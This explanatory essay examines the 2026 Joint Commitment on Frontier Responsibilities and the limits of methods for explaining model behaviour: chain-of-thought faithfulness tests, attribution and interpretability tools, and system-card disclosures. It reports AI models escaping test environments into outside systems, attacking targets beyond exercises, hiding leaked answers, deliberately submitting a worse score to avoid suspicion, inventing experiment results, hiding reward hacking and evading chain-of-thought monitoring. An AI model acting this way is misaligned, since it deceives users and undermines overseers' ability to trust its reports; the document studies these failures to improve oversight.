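# AI developers' duties to explain and safety-check their own systems: requirements and shortcomings

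## What the two duties are and where the proposals come from

Governments and AI companies have proposed that developers of advanced AI (the companies that train the models, whether or not they also sell access to them) take on a duty to explain and a duty to self-check. Under the duty to explain, a developer sets out how it built its system, what the system can do, why it behaves as it does and why the company thinks release is safe. Under the duty to self-check, the developer tests its own system for danger and acts on the result. Both duties mainly concern frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the most capable level of their time. The leading current example is the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, a voluntary pledge that six companies and President Donald Trump signed on 29 September 2026.

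The first argument for giving these duties to the developer is that it has the training records, the unreleased versions of the model and the staff who know where the problems were. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that, after the September signing, Trump told reporters it is "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models". The obvious worry is that the developer also earns its money by releasing the model.

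A developer can fulfil one duty without the other, for example by testing a model thoroughly and publishing nothing, or by publishing a long account of a model it has barely tested. In practice, most developers partly fulfil both in a system card, the document a company publishes with a new model to report its tests, risks and safeguards.

People sometimes call the duty to explain "self-explainability", which is misleading because the word can also mean that the model explains itself. Suppose a chatbot refuses to answer a chemist's routine question. If the chemist asks why, the chatbot will produce fluent reasons, but these are also model output and may not match the computation that led to the refusal. The developer's explanation might instead report that a separate filter blocks certain chemical names, that the company made the filter strict after a worrying test, and how often the filter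 blocks harmless questions. A company may offer a model's own statements as evidence, but it must then give some reason to believe them. The current proposals place the duty on the company because it can make a promise and be held accountable for breaking it.

### Who checks, and what they check

A developer may check its models because it promised to or because the law requires it. Under self-regulation, companies set and apply their own rules, and no outside body can compel them to comply. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, describes the September pledge as a path toward a self-regulatory standard. Under mandated self-assessment, the same staff may run the same tests, but the state can punish a company that fails to run them.

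California has had a frontier AI law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), since 2025. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that how the state carries it out will matter for AI governance well beyond California. CGTN (2026), the Chinese state broadcaster, contrasted the European Union AI Act's binding obligations on safety testing and incident reporting for the most powerful models with Washington's voluntary approach.

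It also matters who does the checking, which can be the developer, an outsider the developer pays, or a public body. This is separate from whether the law requires the check. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), developers agreed in May 2026 to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, evaluate models before public release and study them afterwards. CAISI examines these models because the companies consented. A law can also require a company to check itself without providing for a government inspection.

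Readers of company pledges can easily miss the difference between checking a model and checking the company's controls. To check a model for hacking ability, an evaluator gives it hacking tasks and records the results. To check the controls, an auditor asks whether the company has a hacking test, whether staff ran it on the right version of the model, and whether the result reached somebody with the authority to act. Both checks are worth doing, but controls can work as designed and still let a dangerous model through if the design was poor. For example, a company could pass an audit of its procedures every year with a hacking test so easy that no result would alarm anyone.

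### From the 2023 pledges to the Joint Commitment

The first voluntary promises came in July 2023, when seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon, made commitments at President Biden's White House that outlined both duties. The companies promised to have insiders and outsiders test their systems before release, and to report publicly on what their models could and could not do.

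Starting in September 2023, several companies published safety frameworks, which are policies stating which capabilities would be dangerous and what the company will do if a model has them. Sixteen companies agreed to publish one at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Each company promised to set thresholds for severe risk, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below them. The deadline for publishing was the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025. In March 2025 METR counted twelve companies with a published framework.

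Washington added to its own arrangements in 2026. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with alarming hacking abilities. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary framework for developers to share advanced models. That same month, OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* counted the White House voluntary commitments among the building blocks of a national system that already existed. Early in August the White House called in OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others to settle the details, as Nolan (2026) reported for Fortune in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, notes that the administration reportedly finished the framework and then declined to make it public. Outsiders therefore cannot compare a company's conduct with the framework's rules.

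The Center for American Progress also recounts that, besides relying on promises, the government applied export controls in June to two of Anthropic's models, Fable and Mythos, which forced the company to withdraw them from public access.

A series of accidents turned these arrangements into a public pledge. Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta disclosed testing incidents of their own (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that companies and countries coordinate a slowdown in AI development. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI supported the idea.

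Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, did not support calls for a coordinated approach. He wrote on X that each lab has both the "responsibility and incentive" to train its models at a safe pace, and can do so on its own. He also said that companies already face "significant liability" for harm, and that Meta had delayed its Muse agent for several months to make it safe without first asking its rivals to do the same (ABC News, *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach*, 2026).

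Few people would deny that a lab has the responsibility. Whether it has the incentive is an empirical question that depends largely on whether the company pays for the harm it causes. Zuckerberg's evidence on this is mixed. Duball cites the prospectus for Anthropic's planned share sale, in which the company warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" and said it was unclear which laws might apply. The warning supports Zuckerberg on the size of the liability, but a cost that nobody can estimate is a poor guide to how much testing is enough. The Muse example is also only partly relevant, because Meta delayed the release of a product and the dispute was about the pace of development. Amodei's call for coordination makes sense only if a lab that slows down alone puts itself at a disadvantage, and we can't judge the size of that disadvantage from one delayed product.

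Two weeks later, Zuckerberg's position had more or less become the government's. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, broke the story for Semafor and traced the idea for the pledge to the previous week's state dinner for the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, summarizes both Semafor's and Politico's reporting. Zuckerberg talked at the dinner with Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House. He then spoke to Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, and circulated a draft before the White House lunch. Semafor relied on one source, and two more confirmed the account. Politico's five sources described Zuckerberg as the chief architect, though two of them added that Huang and administration officials helped shape the text.

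These sources are all anonymous, some may have spoken to both outlets, and Meta declined to comment to Politico. Zuckerberg said publicly that the leaders had drafted a list of principles together. It is reasonable to believe that he started the pledge and circulated the draft, but the reporting doesn't support the claim that he was its sole author. The pledge's wording is at least consistent with the sources' account, since the signatories declare that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", which is close to what Zuckerberg had posted in the middle of the month.

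### The four layers

Trump posted the pledge as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, but the document is titled Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI of every kind, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83*, so the first name does not mean the contents are more ambitious. The text fills one page, with a second page for signatures. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes most of it.

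In the Joint Commitment, companies that train and deploy frontier models promise four "layers of controls and audits". The arrangement resembles the way large listed companies handle their accounts. Managers keep controls over the books, an internal audit team tests those controls, an outside accounting firm examines them, and a committee of independent directors receives the reports. However, the Joint Commitment is not backed by published standards like those accountants follow, or by a law like the securities law that punishes companies for misstating their books.

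**Internal controls.** Each company will put in place "robust internal controls to monitor the capabilities and alignment of their models". Alignment here means, roughly, whether a model pursues the aims its developer intends. The monitoring covers training as well as deployment, which is a strength because several of the summer's accidents happened during testing, before any customer was involved. It extends to "areas like" cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, so the list is open-ended. The companies promise only to monitor dangerous capabilities, but on hacking they go further and promise to prevent their models from breaking into computer systems or gaining access that nobody intended.

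**An internal team that verifies the controls.** Each company will also "empower an internal team" to make sure that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended and that somebody fixes any problems. This separates the people who run a safeguard from the people who check it. The value of that separation depends on how much power the team has, such as whether it can overrule a product manager a week before launch, which the signatories left to each company to decide.

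**An independent external auditor or evaluator.** The outsider's task is to assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", with no stated duty to test the model. "Intended" here means intended by the company, so if a developer plans a weak test for biological danger and runs it faithfully, an auditor who keeps to this wording must report that the test is operating as intended. "Evaluator" usually means someone who tests models directly, and a company could invite one to do so, but the clause gives auditors and evaluators the same job. Each company is to "partner with" its auditor, which suggests that the company will choose the firm. The clause does not specify who pays or how much the auditor may see. The signatories also did not name any auditors, which Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026)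 pointed out to employers who buy these companies' products.

The last layer is an independent committee of the board. Its directors oversee the work, receive reports from the internal and external auditors and the teams that run the controls, and make sure that the company fixes the problems they report. Because the committee hears directly from the auditors, it does not have to depend on the chief executive's version of events, but it is still part of the company.

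The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. They acknowledged that it may eventually make sense to turn the four steps into law, and committed to following the steps in the meantime.

Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies were already taking some of these measures in some form or had promised them before.

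### Who signed, and what "morally binding" meant

Mascellino lists six signatories besides Trump: Amodei for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Huang for Nvidia, Musk for xAI, Sundar Pichai for Google and Zuckerberg for Meta. Brockman is OpenAI's president; Altman, its chief executive, did not sign. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign either, although Stan reports that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, and Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, attended the lunch. By early December, however, Microsoft had joined Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Nvidia in backing the Dumfries House Principles, ten commitments to "responsible development" that grew out of a meeting with King Charles III in Scotland, according to LaCasse in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*.

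Trump called the Joint Commitment "morally binding", a phrase with no legal meaning. He explained it in terms of commercial survival and peer pressure, saying "If something goes wrong, their companies are at stake" and that the companies would be "policing each other". Speaker Johnson, standing with him, called the Joint Commitment a statement of principles with voluntary commitments. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports both men's remarks.

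Under the four layers on the page the companies signed, each company watches itself with an auditor's help, and none can look inside a rival, despite the talk of companies policing each other. They will learn about each other at the regular meetings or from the news. Rugaber and colleagues report that Trump also spoke of a committee of about ten people to "watch over the whole enterprise", and of appointing someone to oversee the agreement. The four layers include neither.

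People close to the deal disagreed about how much it had settled. Amodei stressed that the pact was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks declared that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Zuckerberg also called it a start.

### What the signatories left out

There is no deadline, so a company that has not yet hired an auditor or formed a board committee is not late.

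There is no test standard either. The signatories left that work to future meetings, and until they finish it, each company decides what makes a control "robust" and which test results are cause for concern. Two companies could run very different tests for the same danger and both meet their commitments.

The omission most relevant to the duty to explain is publication. Under the four layers, the teams and the auditors report to the board committee, and the reports go no further. No company promises to publish its test results, its auditor's findings or even its auditor's name, or to send them to the government. Johnson told reporters that the leaders would provide "oversight and transparency". The Joint Commitment sets out the oversight, but on transparency the companies speak of building trust with customers and the public without undertaking to tell them anything in particular. It is therefore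 almost entirely a promise by the companies to check themselves, and its promise to explain is weaker than the one several of them made in 2023.

A breach carries no penalty. Duball found no enforcement mechanism in the announcement, and noted that Trump named the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would deal with bad actors, but not the Federal Trade Commission, which polices misleading claims by businesses. Earlier promises without penalties have held up unevenly.

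Finally, nobody gains the power to stop a release. The board committee must ensure that the company fixes the problems it finds, but the signatories did not say that a model has to wait until those problems are fixed. The auditor can only report a failure. A company's directors can still halt a launch, as they could before September, but no condition requires them to. The Seoul commitments of 2024 included such a condition, and Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI all accepted it.

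## What current methods can explain about a model's behaviour

Legislators could fix most of these omissions by adding a deadline, a penalty and a duty to publish. But a law can't make a developer know why its model did something, and how much the developer can truthfully explain depends on the methods its engineers have.

If a court asks a developer to explain one of its model's actions, the engineers can read the reasoning the model wrote before acting, calculate how much each part of the input mattered, or measure what happened inside the network. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it matches the actual cause of the behaviour, and plausible if it sounds right to the reader. Readers can judge plausibility from the explanation alone, but testing faithfulness requires an experiment, usually changing the supposed cause and checking whether the behaviour changes.

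### The model's written reasoning

Most frontier models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before giving the user an answer. The chain of thought is often thousands of words long, and the answer is shorter. Developers are reluctant to release the raw chain of thought, partly because rivals could train their own models on it.

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes several ways a model's written reasoning can mislead, with a test for each. A model may settle on its answer as soon as it has processed the prompt and then write a justification. To detect this, researchers plant a cue in the prompt and check whether the reasoning mentions it. A model may also need the extra computation that comes with writing, even though the words don't describe that computation. To test for this, researchers corrupt or delete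 part of the reasoning and check whether the answer gets worse. Finally, the wording may carry content that an ordinary reader would miss, in which case paraphrasing the reasoning should make the model perform worse.

In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether two models, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, acknowledge in their chains of thought the hints that change their answers. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes the experiment and repeats it on a larger scale. The experimenter asks a model a multiple-choice question, then asks again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a remark that a professor favours option C or a tag that seems to reveal the answer key. If the model switches to the hinted option, the experimenter treats the hint as the cause and checks whether the chain of thought acknowledges it.

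Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%. Unfaithful explanations tended to be longer than faithful ones, so length is not a sign of faithfulness. Reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for good results, raised the rates a little before they levelled off. When that training led a model to exploit hints for reward, its reasoning mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

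These figures might look better in ordinary use. In these tests, a hint in a multiple-choice question lets a model reach an answer without reasoning, so it can leave the hint out of its explanation without affecting the answer. Models had also improved. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that three models trained to reason in writing described such cues much more reliably than models without that training.

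Young's repeat, in March 2026, covered 12 models that anyone can download, 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. Depending on the model, the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7% (ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash) to 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale) of those cases. This rate had little to do with model size but varied a good deal with the kind of hint. The reasoning acknowledged hints from a stolen answer key 79.4% of the time, compared with 53.9% for a professor's opinion and 35.5% for a claim that the model had given the same answer before. The models' reasoning was therefore least informative about social pressure, which users often apply without meaning to.

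DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% for faithfulness in Young's version of the test, nearly double the earlier figure. Young attributes the difference to blunter hints, possible updates to the model and a looser standard for what counts as an acknowledgement. Because a faithfulness rate depends on both the model and the test, a company that quotes one without describing the test tells the reader little.

Users usually see even less than these figures indicate. By a rough keyword count, the 12 models mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of their chains of thought but only about 28.6% of their final answers. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its chains of thought and none of its final answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), which uses the same dataset, found that the reasoning and the answer diverged in 55.4% of 10,506 cases. A developer that keeps the chain of thought can often give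 a better explanation than the user received.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes a more realistic version of the hint test. The testers gave the model programming tasks whose solution was already in the files, for example in an earlier change that had been reversed. In 70.1% of cases, Mythos 5.1 used a leaked answer without telling the user. A user reading its final message would find a plausible account of how the model arrived at the fix, but that account would often be wrong.

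The results on hidden content are more reassuring. Anthropic tested whether Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, hid signals in its written reasoning, such as a choice between bullets and numbers that might store information for later. It had another model paraphrase the reasoning in 9,000 mathematics transcripts, which should erase most such signals, then trained one copy of the underlying model on the original reasoning and another on the paraphrases. The copies performed about equally well, so most of what the model used in its reasoning was probably there in plain language. The experiment covered only mathematics, and Anthropic notes that a model without a hidden code may still leave relevant things unwritten.

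A chain of thought can be useful for oversight even if it is not an exact record. Researchers call this weaker property monitorability, meaning that someone who reads the reasoning can catch misbehaviour. Monitorability got worse in 2026. In September OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" in monitorability for its new model, GPT-6 Astra, and a great expansion in the tasks it can do without writing any reasoning. According to Davies and Bearman, press reports attributed this to a design that lets the model do more of its reasoning internally, which OpenAI has not categorically confirmed. Google DeepMind said its Gemini 4 Argon was harder to monitor than past models, though its reasoning stayed legible.

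Astra is much better than its predecessors at controlling what appears in its chain of thought. Testers measure this by, for example, telling a model not to mention a certain word while it reasons. A model would probably need this skill to hide something on purpose, but having it doesn't make the model's reasoning unfaithful. Davies and Bearman found that Anthropic and OpenAI each report some evaluations of faithfulness, but that no leading developer reports evaluations covering all the ways reasoning can fail.

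### Asking a model about itself

A company can also ask the model afterwards why it acted as it did. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) gives reason to doubt that the answers reflect real introspection, since models may offer coherent but misleading reasons to please the user. Asking for an explanation may also alter the decision. A model can give different outputs and different explanations when run twice on the same input, so a faithfulness test on a single run is weak evidence.

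Some researchers have tried to train models to explain themselves more accurately. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) examines whether a model can learn to describe its own internal mechanisms, and whether its access to them lets it do so better than a different model could. Several studies of this sort conclude that a model does explain its own internals better than other models do. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) accepts this finding but argues that it is not evidence of introspection. On its account, the advantage comes from the architecture, because a model already works in its own internal format, while an outside model must first learn to translate it. A court would not need to settle this dispute, because an accurate report would be useful however the model produced it.

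The evidence on whether models accurately report their own internal states is mixed. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers insert the internal pattern for a known concept into a working model and check whether the model reports it. Because they inserted the concept themselves, they know what a correct report would be and what caused it. Models pass this test only some of the time. Engineers can use such reports as leads to investigate, but the reports are weak evidence on their own because their wording doesn't show which ones are accurate.

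*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models' explanations of their own behaviour help predict what they will do. For each of 18 models, a second model predicted the first model's behaviour with and without its explanation. The explanations raised the share of correct predictions for every model, by between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points, which is good evidence that they contain real information. Even the best models' explanations, however, corrected only about a third of the predictions that would otherwise have been wrong.

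### Attribution

Attribution methods estimate how much each input feature contributed to a decision the model has already made. The engineer supplies the model, the input and a reference input for comparison, and gets back a score for each feature. Some methods replace a feature and rerun the model. Others use gradients, which measure how much the output would change if a feature changed slightly.

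A hypothetical lender uses a model that starts at 30 points, adds 1 for every £1,000 of the applicant's income, subtracts 5 for each missed payment and subtracts 15 if the applicant lives in a listed postcode. The lender approves anyone who reaches 60. An applicant who earns £40,000, has missed one payment and lives in a listed postcode scores 30 + 40 − 5 − 15 = 50, so the lender refuses her.

The lender might tell the applicant that her missed payment counted against her. This is true, and most people would accept it as a sensible reason. But with a clean record she would have scored 55, and the lender would still have refused the loan. The missed payment is therefore a plausible explanation of the refusal but not a causal one. Her postcode is a causal explanation, because with a different one she would have scored 65 and got the loan. So is her income, because an extra £10,000 would have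 brought her to exactly the 60 she needed.

An attribution method divides up the gap between a loan applicant's score and a reference score, so the result depends on whom the lender compares her with. For example, the typical approved applicant might earn £50,000, have no missed payments, live outside the listed postcodes and score 80. The typical approved applicant from her own postcode might earn £70,000, have no missed payments and score 85.

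| Source of the gap | Compared with all approved applicants | Compared with approved applicants from her postcode |
|---|---|---|
| Lower income | 10 | 30 |
| Missed payment | 5 | 5 |
| Postcode | 15 | 0 |
| Total | 30 | 35 |

Every number in the table is correct. Her postcode accounts for half the gap between her and all approved applicants, but none of the gap between her and her neighbours, because they share it. She was still refused the loan because of her postcode.

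The natural test of an attribution is to change the input feature it ranks highest and rerun the model. This is easy when a model has three inputs, but harder for a language model, whose input may be thousands of words that depend on one another. Deleting one word can leave a sentence so odd that the model reacts to the oddness rather than to the missing word. Input attribution is also inherently limited, because it can show that a phrase mattered but not what the network did with it.

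### Looking inside the network

A language model represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers called an activation, which successive layers of the network transform. Interpretability researchers record these activations while the model runs and look for concepts and computations in them. One common tool, the sparse autoencoder, breaks an activation into features from a learned dictionary, and a person or another model must then work out what each feature stands for.

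*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a tool that describes a model's activations in sentences. It uses two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser turns an activation *h* into a short text, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone, producing *ĥ*. Both are trained to minimise the squared distance between *h* and *ĥ*. If the reconstructor can rebuild an activation from a text, the text presumably contains much of what was in the activation.

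The researchers score the result by the fraction of variance explained:

1 − (average squared distance between *h* and *ĥ*) ÷ (average squared distance between *h* and the mean activation)

A tool that always guessed the mean activation would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The researchers' tool scored 0.6 to 0.8. This score measures how well the tool predicts activations at a single layer, so it doesn't mean that the tool explains 60–80% of the model's behaviour. The part of the activations that the text fails to capture could have produced the action in question.

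The training doesn't require the tool's sentences to be true, so the researchers tested them in other ways. When Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme, the tool's text indicated that it planned to end on "rabbit". The researchers changed the text to "mouse", converted both versions back into activations and added the difference to the activations of the running model. The rhyme then changed to "mouse" or "house", which is good evidence that the text described something that influenced the output, though the intervention worked only about half the time. The researchers also paraphrased the texts and translated them into French. This barely affected the reconstruction, so the texts probably didn't rely on a hidden code.

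The hardest test used a model that researchers had trained to exploit known errors in its grading system and to hide that it was doing so. An AI investigator with the tool could trace the bad behaviour to its cause without seeing any training data. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably improve the investigator's results.

The sentences also contain many false details. For a passage on Korean history, the tool referred to a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. The researchers therefore trust general themes over specifics, and give more weight to a claim that recurs across neighbouring tokens. These rules of thumb come from claims about the input, which anyone can check against the text. It is harder to know whether they hold equally well for claims about the model's motives.

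### Interpretability in real assessments

Anthropic has used this tool to examine models before release. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The tool's texts indicated that the model internally represented the user as a non-native English speaker, often before any plausible clue had appeared. The researchers suspected that the cause was faulty training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language, and they found such examples when they looked.

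They also looked for signs that the model had recognised a test without saying so in writing, since a model that knows it is being tested may behave unusually well. The tool flagged 4% of transcripts of ordinary coding work, which they treated as background noise. It flagged more than 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in writing. These percentages are more useful for comparing evaluations than for counting how often the model recognised a test. On the one evaluation where the model often wrote that it suspected a test, the tool found fewer cases than simply reading the responses did, apparently because the researchers sampled only fifty tokens from each response.

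The assessment of Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 applied the tool more broadly. An AI investigator went through transcripts that Anthropic's monitoring had flagged and looked for places where the internal readings differed from what the model wrote. In one, the model had rewritten the computer opponent in a browser game and reported that the second version won decisively "in my runs", although the model had no means of running code. At those words, the tool's text described an invented account of an experiment that never took place. In other transcripts, the model reasoned at length about whether to take a harmful action when, according to the readings, it had already decided to take it. A company that quoted this written deliberation as the reason for the action would misrepresent why the model acted, even if the quotation was accurate.

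Anthropic's account of this work lists kinds of behaviour but doesn't say what share of the model's behaviour the readings explain. The sample could not have supported such a figure, because it consisted of transcripts already flagged as worrying, mostly from an early version of the model. The available figures measure narrower things. A third-party wiki page, *claude mythos preview*, quotes Anthropic's finding that in about 29% of transcripts from its main set of behavioural tests, the model privately considered whether it was being tested. For Mythos 5, in June, Anthropic reported only that the model's internals indicated awareness that some reckless actions were transgressive. A developer in 2026 could therefore truthfully tell a court that it can sometimes explain a chosen incident, but that nobody has measured how often.

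The Opus 4.6 audit also shows how much work one such explanation takes. A user asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the testers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict.

The internal readings indicated that the model had computed 491 while reading the question and then used that stored answer instead of the tool's. References to deception appeared only at the token where it misreported the result, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy without planning to deceive. Someone who read only the final message would reasonably but wrongly conclude that the model had run the code and passed on the result. Someone who also saw the tool's output might suspect deliberate deception, or suppose that the model had noticed an error and corrected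 it.

They checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates the effect of internal features on a particular output. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was already active while the model processed the problem, and it outweighed the feature for 92 that came from the tool. The user got the right answer this time, but favouring its own arithmetic over the tool's result would lead the model to a wrong answer whenever only the tool was right. The explanations also call for different repairs. A developer who believed that the model had caught a faulty tool would fix only the tool.

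### How a company can choose the flattering explanation

A company can make its model look good without lying. The lender in the example could publish the comparison with the applicant's neighbours, and an auditor would find the arithmetic correct. The lender could also truthfully tell the applicant that £10,000 more in income would have got her the loan, without mentioning the postcode.

Young scored the same transcripts in two ways and got very different rates of faithful reasoning. One method began with a keyword search, counted the reasoning as faithful if it used words associated with the hint, and sent only unclear cases to a panel of AI judges. The other had a single AI judge decide in every case whether the answer actually depended on the hint. The overall faithfulness rate was 82.6% with the keyword method and 69.7% with the single judge. For Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, the rates were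 98.9% and 68.3%, which ranked it first of the 12 models under the keyword method and seventh under the single judge. A developer free to choose the method could therefore report the more favourable result.

Definitions of faithful reasoning vary. Anthropic publishes a score for "unfaithful thinking", which it defines as reasoning that would surprise someone who had seen only the model's final output. A model could get a good score by writing reasons that match its answer but have nothing to do with how it reached that answer. The score is a useful measure of whether the written reasoning is consistent with the output, but many readers will assume it measures whether the reasoning reflects what caused the output.

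The choice of layer can change what an interpretability tool finds. In the model with the concealed motive, the tool detected the motive when the researchers trained it on a layer just before the middle of the network. When they used a later layer, its output included some of the model's odd preferences but didn't connect them to the grading system. An honest engineer could pick the later layer, miss the motive, and report only a few quirks that seem harmless.

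None of these findings shows that a developer has chosen its methods to flatter itself, but developers could do so, and outsiders would struggle to notice because disclosures about written reasoning rest mainly on private tests. Davies and Bearman want companies to report results from a suite of faithfulness tests but would let each company choose the tests, partly so that the tests can keep up with research and partly to make gaming harder. The second reason is doubtful, because although a company can train for a fixed test, a company that chooses its own tests can run several and publish the best result. Companies could prevent this selection by naming their method before seeing the result. Giving qualified outsiders the raw reasoning, as Davies and Bearman also recommend, would let them run the tests that the company left out.

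### When a partial explanation is enough

Defenders of these methods reply that an incomplete explanation can still reveal a fault. Baker and colleagues, as summarised by Young, argue that a chain of thought can be very informative for monitoring even when it is not strictly faithful. Two examples support this view. The tool that got details of the Korean history passage wrong also led Anthropic to the faulty training data. OpenAI has said that its system for monitoring written reasoning would probably have caught its agents' activity in the Hugging Face hacking incident if the system had been running.

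Written reasoning exposed another problem in a test of Mythos Preview. The model found the correct answers to a prediction task through access it was not supposed to use. It wrote in its reasoning that a near-perfect score "would look suspicious", and it submitted a slightly worse one. The scores alone would have shown only a strong result. As Anthropic acknowledged, the reasoning may not have fully explained the model's motive, but it was enough to justify an investigation.

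In the language-switching case, the explanation gave the researchers a lead, which they then confirmed with evidence that did not depend on the tool. A false lead would have wasted some of their time. The reply is weakest where nobody can make such a check, as with a claim that a model privately approved of its own conduct.

Chain-of-thought monitoring also depends on the model needing to write out a plan in order to form it, so Astra's ability to do more without writing is worrying. Training can also make the written reasoning less reliable as evidence. If a developer penalises certain content in it, the model may learn to leave out a bad intention but still act on it.

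Partial explanations are better at finding faults than at ruling them out. A single sentence about avoiding suspicion can reveal a problem, but a thousand transcripts without one may mean only that the model didn't write it down. None of the experiments supports a developer treating the lack of such evidence as proof of safety.

The same limit applies to people who want a reason for a single decision, whether or not the law entitles them to one. An engineer looking for bad training data can use explanations that are faithful only some of the time, because the errors average out over many cases. But an applicant who has been refused has only her own case, and she cannot tell whether the explanation in her letter is faithful.

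## What developers publish about their systems

Most of these methods require access to a model's raw reasoning or internals, so outsiders can rarely use them and depend on what the developer publishes. Besides safety frameworks and system cards, developers can publish risk reports and safety cases. A risk report covers the company's models over several months, including some it has not released. A safety case is an argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, with evidence for each step.

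The rules in a safety framework can change often. Anthropic (2026) calls its safety framework voluntary, and three new versions took effect between 29 April and 8 July 2026. The company posts a helpful marked-up comparison with each version, but anyone checking whether a model complied must first work out which version applied at the time.

### What OpenAI published about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September, the day it released the model. Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity in the company's safety framework. Roughly, this means the model can find unknown flaws in well-defended software and turn them into working attacks without human help. OpenAI rated Astra High, one level lower, for biological and chemical weapons, and below High for the ability to improve AI.

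Much of the card is frank. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known browser flaws into attacks, but OpenAI warned that the score may be too high because Astra's training data may have covered old flaws. The card also reports some unflattering results from outside testers. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated hacking exercises in which it could apparently reach the internet. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more clearly ruled it out.

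OpenAI wrote much less about how it built the model. It said it trained the model on "diverse datasets", filtered them partly to reduce personal information, and used reinforcement learning to teach it to reason. It gave no figures for the amount of data, computing power or model size. Anthropic also disclosed little about how it built Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, released in June. *Behold Mythos!*, an article on the release, lists their parameter count, architecture, training data and methods as undisclosed, despite a lengthy system card.

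OpenAI also withheld some of its safety evidence. Its chapter on safeguards summarizes an unpublished internal Safeguards Report, which contains details that could help attackers. The company's leaders relied on the internal report to reach their published conclusion that the safeguards were good enough for launch. OpenAI left out three detailed scenarios for biological attacks, and the names of a browser and an operating system that Astra had broken into.

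How much an outsider could check depends on the claim:

| Claim in the card | Who could check it |
|---|---|
| Scores on HealthBench, a public test of medical answers | Anyone with access to the model |
| 100% on ExploitBench | Someone with a version that lacks the cyber safeguards, since the released version blocks most such work |
| Working attacks on a browser and an operating system | The makers of that software, to whom OpenAI reported the flaws |
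| 34 serious misbehaviour flags in 54,218 simulated coding tasks, against 73 for the previous model | Nobody outside OpenAI, because the tasks come from its own staff |
| Safeguards sufficient for release | Only someone who has read the internal Safeguards Report |

The coding comparison is one of OpenAI's main reasons for calling Astra better aligned than its predecessor. The company defined what counts as a serious flag and described four examples, so readers can criticise the method, but they can't check the count for mistakes.

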